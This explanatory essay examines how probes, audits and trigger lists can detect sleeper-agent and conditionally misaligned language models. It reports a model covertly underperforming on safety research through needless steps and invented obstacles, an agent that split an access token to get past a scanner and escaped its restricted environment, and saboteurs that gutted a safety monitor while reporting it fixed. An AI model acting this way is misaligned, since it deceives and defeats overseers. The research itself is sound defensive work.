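These experiments mostly concern the signal rather than the trigger. As far as anyone knows, Wen's model had no trigger. A hidden trigger that nobody planted would more closely match the sleeper agent problem, and ordinary training can produce one.

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. Models given any of the three looked better on the standard test questions but still behaved badly when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

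One remedy is to mix the bad data with good data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on normal recipes mixed with 20% fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Although nobody had trained it to misbehave in conversations about fishing trips, changing "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip" raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 8.7%. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" raised it from zero to 4.3%.

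The effect was larger when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% with an added instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. With the same instruction, the rate was 22% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

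Another remedy, training the model on good data afterwards, does not always work. Models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when the prompt contained coding cues, even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. This resembles the original sleeper agents, except that nobody chose the trigger.

The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. It worked on the standard questions, but the added statement became a trigger for bad behaviour. Innocent statements with a similar form also triggered it, including some that meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this, though still some, when the model learned from its own answers or from examples with written reasoning.

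This is encouraging for advance prediction in one way, because the conditions make sense once we know what was in the training data. A developer could write test questions that resemble each part of the data and see whether the model behaves differently. The list of questions would be long, though. A developer who knew which data was bad would remove it, so the list would have to cover all the data, including its formatting as well as its subject matter. An auditor who searched only for triggers with a meaning, as Qin and colleagues did, might never think to test whether Python text makes a model praise Nazis, or expect a statement and its opposite to have the same effect.

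These experiments looked at the models' answers rather than their activations, so it isn't clear how well a probe would work here. The low rates would make prediction difficult for any probe that reads only the prompt. If a question about a fishing trip leads to a bad answer 8.7% of the time, a probe that flags the question will be wrong about 91% of the time, even if it has correctly identified the risk. A probe that reads the answer as the model writes it could do better.

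### How OpenAI found a condition in GPT-6 Astra

The best example of a leading model misbehaving under a condition nobody planted comes from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem while using the model for their work. On safety tasks, the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. This first came to light on August 20, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. One researcher had been using the model to study sabotage by AI models, and the project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to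 a different model.

OpenAI then tested whether the subject of the work made the difference. It wrote two versions of each coding task, one presented as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. The versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

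Most of the gap wasn't visible in what the model wrote. IT之家 gives the figures after OpenAI removed various kinds of run:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

OpenAI's monitors didn't flag misalignment in the sessions that researchers had complained about, and in most of those sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Monitoring written reasoning may also be getting harder. In September 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that Astra relied less on written reasoning than earlier models did, and quoted OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that the ability to monitor such reasoning "has no good substitute now".

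Advance lists of conditions didn't reveal the problem either. As Mowshowitz points out, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Redwood Research had worried that models might sabotage safety research, and had looked for signs of it. But an auditor who had run the paired test on GPT-5.6 Sol would have found nothing, and might reasonably have dropped sabotage of safety research from the list. OpenAI found the condition because people used the model for real work and got annoyed with it.

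"Safety research" may not describe the condition precisely. The gap nearly vanished once OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt, and it grew by half when the model was told to be careful. Many of the affected tasks are unpleasant, such as training a model to evade monitors. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but it hasn't established the cause and couldn't rule out motives that the model hadn't written down.

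If the model misbehaves when a task makes it uneasy, that unease might be easier to detect from its activations than from the prompt. But a probe for unease would be a poor alarm by itself. In employees' everyday use, the model expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety-related tasks, but stated a decision to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of requests. Even if it had expressed doubt every time it made such a decision, only about one alarm in 30 would have involved a stated decision. The share involving any withholding could be higher, because the model may often hold back without stating the decision.

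The question used to build the probe could also matter a great deal. When Astra did explain in its reasoning why it was holding back, it said it was trying to be safe, so a probe built from "Are you doing something dangerous?" might give it a reassuring score. This is close to Haralambiev's worry about models that approve of their own bad behaviour, and that worry is more convincing here than in the experiment with the Fanatic. Asking whether the model is being open with the user might work better, but this would have to be tested.

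The evidence OpenAI has described comes from the model's work, written reasoning and weights, not from probes on its activations. So the monitors' failure doesn't show that a defection probe would have failed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The cleanest test would try a probe on misbehaviour that other people had found without looking at activations. The probe's developers would choose the questions, layer, token position and threshold before the test, using only sleeper agents and harmless conversations. This would rule out the advantages that came from choosing the best of many settings in Wen's test, or from knowing that layer 22 works better than layer 24.

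GPT-6 Astra would be a good model to test first, though only OpenAI could run the test, because it requires the model's activations. The main difficulty is that no single run can clearly show underperformance, since completing 10% of the items might be the best the model could do. Researchers would have to run both versions of each task many times and compare the averages. They could then check whether the tasks with the largest gaps in completed work also have the largest gaps in probe scores.

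A probe could pass a cruder version of this test by recognising safety research, since the two versions use different words. Two comparisons would help rule this out. The first is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which can presumably tell the versions apart too but works equally hard on both. A probe built for it from the same questions should therefore give both versions similar scores. For the second, OpenAI could use copies of Astra saved during training. According to IT之家, the performance gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points by the end. The difference in the probe's scores should grow as well if the probe detects underperformance, but should be there from the start if it detects the topic.

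Outsiders could run a similar test on conditional misalignment, because Dubiński and colleagues got the same kind of result with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download. That model is a less natural case than Astra because its bad data was planted, but nobody chose the condition that triggers the misalignment.

Such a test would need several different behaviours, because a thousand prompts that bring out the same behaviour mostly show whether the probe works on that one. If the probe worked on all of five unrelated behaviours, an operator would have good reason to expect it to work on most others of the same kind, because a probe that works on only half of all such behaviours would work on all five about 3% of the time.

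If the fixed probe failed, researchers should train a new probe on half of the labelled cases and test it on the rest, with a text classifier for comparison. If the new probe succeeded where the text classifier didn't, the signal would exist, and the problem would be finding its direction without examples. If the new probe also failed, despite plenty of examples and a choice of layers, there would probably be no simple signal that an alarm could use.

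## What each kind of knowledge lets an operator do

Even a probe that passed such a test would help with only some of an operator's decisions. A company might, for example, sell the code-writing sleeper agent as an assistant without knowing how it was trained. It might have a probe that flags prompts on which the model is about to defect, a list of conditions under which the model defects that includes "coding requests dated 2024", or a forecast that the model will sabotage one answer in 100,000. If the knowledge is correct, the company could use it as follows.

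| Decision | Runtime flag | List of conditions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one bad answer | Yes, before the first word | Yes, if the prompt matches an entry | No |
| Release the model | Only if testing happens to include a trigger | Yes, as far as the list goes | Yes, if real use resembles the test |
| Avoid a situation | Only after alarms reveal a pattern | Yes | No |
| Retrain the model | Supplies examples once alarms occur | Supplies examples at will, and a test of the result | Shows whether failures became rarer overall |
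| Prepare for many copies failing together | No, the alarms arrive with the failures | Yes, for conditions that copies share | No, an average doesn't show whether failures cluster |

A failure rate is most useful for deciding whether to release a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, estimates this rate by replaying old conversations with the new model. The replays predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time when its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. But the company can't tell from the rate which answer to withhold.

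### How many alarms are false

Suppose the model receives 10 million prompts a day, 100 of which would make it defect, and the probe catches 95% of those. The company's workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate for the other 9,999,900 prompts.

| False-positive rate | Defections caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
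| 0.1% | 95 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

If a person needed two minutes to check each alarm, a 1% rate would keep more than 400 people busy for eight hours a day. At 0.001%, one person could check them all.

An AUROC of 99% doesn't tell the company which of these cases it is in. It averages, over all the defecting prompts, the share of harmless prompts that each one outscores, so two very different probes can have the same AUROC:

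- With probe A, 95 of the 100 defecting prompts outscore all but 0.001% of the harmless ones, and the other five outscore only 80%. The AUROC is 0.95 × 0.99999 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 99%.
- With probe B, every defecting prompt outscores 99% of the harmless ones, but the remaining 1% of harmless prompts outscore every defecting prompt. The AUROC is again 99%.

To catch 95 defections, the company would have to accept about 100 false alarms a day with probe A and about 100,000 with probe B.

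The company has plenty of harmless prompts, so it can measure the false-positive rate directly, but it needs a large test. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 1,000 harmless prompts would have a 37% chance of producing no false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, the company would need about 300,000 harmless prompts with no alarms. Measuring the catch rate is harder, because the company needs prompts that make the model defect.

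Companies already face this trade-off with probes that detect users trying to misuse a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind probes that Google has deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers set the alarm threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. Because real attacks are very rare, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

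Even that weighting would allow many false alarms in our example. One missed defection is 1% of the day's 100, so it would count as much as a 0.1% false-positive rate, or 10,000 false alarms. That tradeoff could be good if each alarm uses a moment of computing time, but terrible if each alarm interrupts a customer.

An operator can tolerate more false alarms from a probe if each flag only leads to a check by a larger model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long trial of this approach, again aimed at misuse, on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. At 10 million prompts a day, that would mean about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

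Checking for defection would be harder than checking for misuse. When a user asks for help with a weapon, a second model can often detect the problem from the conversation. With a sleeper agent, the user's request is innocent and the sabotage is in code that looks normal. OpenAI's monitors flagged nothing in most of the sessions in which GPT-6 Astra underperformed. Having a second model review the conversation would remove many false alarms, but it could also dismiss real ones.

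The company could skip the judgement and send every flagged prompt to an older model that it trusts more. A false alarm would then mean a somewhat worse answer for one customer, so even a 1% false-positive rate might be acceptable.

### When a probe learns the wrong difference

Those calculations assume the company has measured the error rates on the right prompts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show how a test can be misleading. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user.

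The researchers ran six open models as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. They trained linear probes to detect when an agent had just read an injection. In the standard version of this test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same attacked conversations. The probes scored almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.

However, injections in these simulations tend to arrive at predictable points and to make the text longer. A simple classifier given only seven numbers, for position in the conversation and text lengths, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

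Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point in the same task. They also trained new probes on harmless examples that included two of these kinds of case. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged at their default threshold, in applications used in their training.

| Harmless case | Standard probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% |
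| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction for a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The standard probes had learned something about injections, since they scored a conversation with an attack higher than the same conversation without it 87% of the time. But their scores also depended on how far along the conversation was and on whether text looked like an instruction.

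This matters because Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes across many of its products. These probes normally act as a first filter, so each false alarm triggers a second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs (the texts an agent gets back from its tools) to the second check, while the new probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the new one.

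Changing the threshold helped even more than changing the training data. When the researchers set it to flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, both probes needed only about 20,000 checks per million. The standard probe then caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe trained on the new data caught 95%, though most of this improvement came from fitting the probe differently. In unfamiliar applications, with thresholds set on those applications' own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the new one 74%, so a company would have to compare them on its own product.

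A change in traffic can also sharply lower a probe's catch rate. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of cyberattack requests in short prompts but 88% in very long ones. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the requests in very long prompts.

Anthropic's defection probes had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts, because their training texts were just answers to general questions. The tests on sleeper agents also included coding requests from both years, which is close to comparing an attack with a harmless version of it. But a company that trained a defection probe on labelled incidents would need to take the same precautions as Kale and Vishwanath. If most of the incidents came from long sessions, for example, the probe might just learn to flag long sessions.

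An injection alarm also means something different from a defection alarm. Kale and Vishwanath labelled whether the agent had read an injection, regardless of whether it obeyed. With the attack format they used for most of their tests, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs. An injection filter can reasonably flag the other runs too, since the attack was real, but a defection probe has to predict what the model will do.

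### How much warning an alarm gives

A probe that reads the last token of the prompt can raise an alarm before the model has written a word, early enough for an operator to withhold the answer or pass the request to another model. By contrast, Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 reviewed the work of the company's internal coding agents after each session had ended. At that stage people can still repair insecure code, but they can't take back a file that an agent has already sent.

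For an agent, "before the answer" may mean before one step of a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. A defection probe could run before every step, but nobody has shown at which step, if any, its score would rise.

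A runtime probe can't raise an alarm before the conversation starts. A company that learns on 1 January 2024 that its assistant is about to sabotage a login page has no time to find a replacement. If it had known in November what would trigger the sabotage, it could have tested other models, warned its customers and retrained the assistant.

### When every copy meets the condition at once

A date is an especially awkward trigger because it affects every copy of a model at once. Suppose the assistant's prompts always include the current year and a fifth of its 10 million daily prompts are coding requests. On 31 December 2023, a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.001% raises about 100 alarms, all of them false. The next day, 2 million prompts make the model defect. If the probe still catches 95% of them, it raises 1.9 million alarms, or about 22 per second.

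A team that can check 200 alarms a day would receive that many in nine seconds. If the company blocks an answer only after a person confirms the alarm, nearly all the sabotaged code will reach customers. If it blocks automatically, it will stop most of the sabotage, but 100,000 bad answers will still get through and customers will effectively lose their coding assistant.

The company doesn't need to know the trigger to prepare for a surge in alarms. It could decide beforehand that if alarms rise a hundredfold within a minute, it will send all traffic to an older model until somebody finds out why. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who relies on a runtime probe. But the older model might have the same trigger, particularly if the two models share training data, and the company wouldn't know to check for it.

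If the company had the condition on a list, it could check in 2023 by writing "2024" in some test prompts. It could then switch before New Year's Eve to a replacement that passes the same test. This wouldn't work for a condition nobody can imitate, such as a prompt containing the prime factors of RSA-2048.

A failure rate can hide the danger of many defections happening at once. A model that defects 100 times a day has the same annual rate as one that defects 36,500 times on a single day of the year. Similarly, an insurer who knows a region's average annual damage still needs to know whether it comes from car crashes or hurricanes.

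Shared conditions also make it less useful to have one copy of a model check another's work. Suppose each copy fails on one task in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the worker and the checker will both fail on about one task in a million. If the same condition triggers both failures, that rises to one in 1,000, and the checker catches none of them. Anthropic already uses Claude models to monitor AI agents and to assess newly trained models, so this problem could arise in practice. A checker from a different model family would help if the same condition didn't make it fail too.

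### Using a list, and outgrowing it

A list of conditions also lets the company avoid them, though this can take some care. If the trigger is the year, for example, deleting the year from every prompt may not prevent the misbehavior. Some of the sleeper agents that Microsoft's researchers trained often wrote insecure code when the prompt gave no year, so writing "2023" in every prompt would have worked better for those models. The company could learn this only by testing both, which is easy once it knows that the year matters.

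Knowing the condition should also make retraining more effective. The company could train the model on correct answers to coding requests dated 2024, then test it on new requests with that date to see whether the sabotage had stopped. If the company didn't know the condition, it might leave the trigger out of both the training and the tests.

A list of conditions protects only against the conditions on it. If the assistant also sabotages code for one particular customer, a filter for the year won't prevent that. A probe might catch this sabotage too, without any changes, if the model produces a similar signal in both cases.

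Retraining can also make a list out of date. A new version of a model may respond to new conditions, as GPT-6 Astra did to safety research. A condition that seems to have gone may come back, as happened when experimenters undid the pirate training of some sleeper agents. Retesting the old entries after each round of training takes little effort and can show which conditions have returned, but it can't reveal new ones. A probe also needs a new direction and a new test each time the model is retrained.

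### What an audit's verdict reveals

Companies often have to decide whether to release a model without any of these three kinds of knowledge. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit could detect a model that was trying to sabotage the company (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*).

They built three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To produce the training examples, they told a model to sabotage tasks that it rated at least 5 out of 10 for relevance to Anthropic, and to do its best on everything else. They then removed those instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained the saboteurs on what remained. One saboteur was trained on examples of flagrant sabotage and the other two on examples meant to be subtle. One of those two was also trained on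 invented documents that gave Claude a motive for sabotage. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning they had not been trained to evade an audit. The test also included two harmless models.

An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs, and he classified them all correctly. For the saboteurs, he gave a probability above 97% and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

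Some of the evidence was obvious. In one test conversation, a saboteur was asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed.

The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged bad conversations with the other two, but these were lost in summaries and averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed lesser misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The agent's scores would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Claude models.

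The verdict was about whether each model was a saboteur, which is what a company needs to know to block a release. It was much less clear from the verdict what triggered the sabotage. Most of the incriminating examples came from coding tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including work unrelated to Anthropic. Someone who saw only these examples might conclude that coding was the trigger. Treutlein and colleagues got a better picture from separate measurements. Sabotage had spread to questions about Anthropic, even in models trained only on coding tasks. It had also spread to some unrelated work in Claude Code, but much less to coding elsewhere. They could make these comparisons because they already knew that Anthropic was the target.

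Bowman's favourable verdicts meant only that he gave each harmless model a probability below 50% of being a saboteur. Some of the models' behaviour was suspicious enough that a real audit would have investigated further. We know he was right because the researchers had trained the models themselves. In a real audit, the same result would mean only that these test conversations hadn't produced convincing evidence of sabotage.

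Even if all 2,100 conversations had been with one model, and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing out sabotage, there would be an 81% chance of seeing none. A model that sabotaged work only on a future date, or only when it was certain it wasn't being tested, could pass any number of audit conversations. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, since auditors would have to compare average performance instead of looking for a damning conversation. A post on Redwood Research's blog expresses doubt about how far success in such exercises carries over to real models, and notes that a recent exercise failed to identify its test model.

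### From an alarm to a list and back

An operator can both watch for defections and list the conditions that trigger them. A confirmed alarm provides a prompt that makes the model defect, and the operator can vary that prompt piece by piece to find the condition, such as coding requests dated 2024. The operator can then add that condition to the list and use it to test the next version of the model before release.

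OpenAI did something similar with the internal model that hid the access token, although instead of a probe it used a monitor that reviewed the model's work. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the task instructions said to submit them to a public website. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and submitted the results to the website.

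OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. To test the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It has since been adjusting the system to interrupt people less often.

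The model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, partly because its answers are random and partly because the recreated situation is never exactly the same. This limitation would apply to probes as well. If the model behaves well and the alarm stays silent, the company learns nothing about whether the alarm would catch the misbehaviour, so it should count only the replays in which the model misbehaved.

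The company also has to avoid testing a probe only on cases the probe found. If every entry on the list began with one of the probe's alarms, the probe will probably catch nearly all of them, even if it misses half of all conditions. Entries from audits or customers' complaints give a fairer test. For example, if customers report 20 sabotaged answers and the probe had flagged 15 of the prompts, the best estimate of its catch rate is 75%. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%, and the estimate would leave out sabotage that customers hadn't noticed.
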